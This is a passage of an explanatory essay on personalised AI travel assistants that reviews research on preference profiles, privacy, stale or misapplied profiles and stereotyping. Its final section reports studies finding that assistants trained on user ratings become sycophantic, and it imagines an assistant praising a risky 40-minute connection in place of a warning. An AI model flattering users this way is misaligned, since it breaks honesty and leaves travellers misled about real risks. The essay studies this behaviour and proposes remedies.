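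An assistant can save its users this effort by collecting preferences as they come up, as Lee and colleagues' assistant does. Speaking instead of typing led people in that study to express more preferences, but it also added to their mental burden, partly because they had to wait for the assistant and take turns.

The main evidence on privacy is that people revealed more to DeepMind's memory chatbot without feeling that they had. Asking for consent once, at sign-up, doesn't solve this, because people can't yet know what they will reveal. Akbulut and colleagues recommend letting users view and delete what they have shared. Xuan and colleagues' approach keeps the personal part of the system on the user's device, so the record of their habits never has to reach the company.

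These two remedies can conflict. Xuan and colleagues' system stores a user's preferences as directions in a model's internal activity, and Kirk and colleagues' most popular version stores them as ten codes. A person can't read either form or correct mistakes in it. A profile in ordinary words, or in dollars per hour and per stop, is easier to check but reveals more to anyone else who sees it.

### Wrong, outdated and irrelevant profiles

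A wrong profile can be worse than none. An assistant that knows nothing about the three travellers books C, which leaves the $20 traveller with a loss of $189. If a profile wrongly describes that person as the $150 traveller, the assistant books B and the loss rises to $493.

Some preferences last well. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used AI every day had risen sixfold. When allowed to edit the text, 47% did, mostly with small changes. This suggests that many people will correct a profile if they can see and edit it. But preferences that depend on a particular trip are likely to go out of date much sooner.

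A travel assistant could therefore permanently record that a traveller uses a wheelchair, but give their preference for morning flights less weight over time unless recent bookings support it, much as Xuan and colleagues' assistant treats old feedback. Lee and colleagues' assistant updates its record when someone states a preference that conflicts with an earlier one. That works within one booking, but an assistant used for several trips should first ask whether the change is permanent.

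Even a correct fact about a user can make an assistant worse if it is applied in the wrong place. In Xuan and colleagues' simulations, adding the five most relevant recent interactions to the prompt made the assistant behave worse in familiar situations, perhaps because the model gave those interactions too much weight. Similarly, Gan and colleagues found that preference statistics distracted an agent from a clear request. One remedy is to record where each preference applies, as Lee and colleagues do, so that a remark about seats affects only the choice of seat. A travel assistant could likewise record that a traveller wants non-stop flights "when flying with the baby".

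Personalisation also carries a risk when the assistant guesses about the user. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier work in which such guesses led to stereotyping. DeepMind instructed its chatbots to use what people had told them and not to speculate further, so the trial can't show how people react to an assistant that, for example, infers their income from their postcode.

### When pleasing the user becomes the goal

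An assistant that learns from people's approval may also learn to flatter them. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two versions trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher on *sycophancy* (agreeing and praising too readily), 0.63 points higher on behaving like a friend, and 0.46 points higher on giving specific answers.

People gave higher ratings to replies that were more specific, sycophantic or friendly. Among replies of the same length, each extra point of specificity went with a rating 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.2 for sycophancy and 1.1 for friendliness. Multiplying these figures by how much training changed each trait suggests that specificity added roughly 2.2 points to the ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and friendliness 0.7. Flattery did help the trained versions, but people liked them mostly for better reasons.

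A sycophantic travel assistant might praise a plan with a 40-minute connection instead of warning the traveller that they might miss the second flight. The traveller would be pleased when booking. An assistant that remembers the traveller could also tailor its praise to what they respond to. Akbulut and colleagues warn that personalisation and sycophancy could reinforce each other in this way, though they didn't test it. They found signs that people who had used the memory chatbot accepted more of its plausible suggestions in a later task, but not more of its impossible ones.

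An editable profile offers little protection here, because the traveller may have no complaint about what it says. Keeping the alternatives on screen helps more, since a traveller who can see a flight with a two-hour connection can question the assistant's enthusiastic recommendation. Kirk and colleagues also recommend measuring preferences in ways that have real consequences for users, because giving a rating has none. A travel company could do this by training its assistant on ratings given after the trip, when travellers know whether they made the connection.
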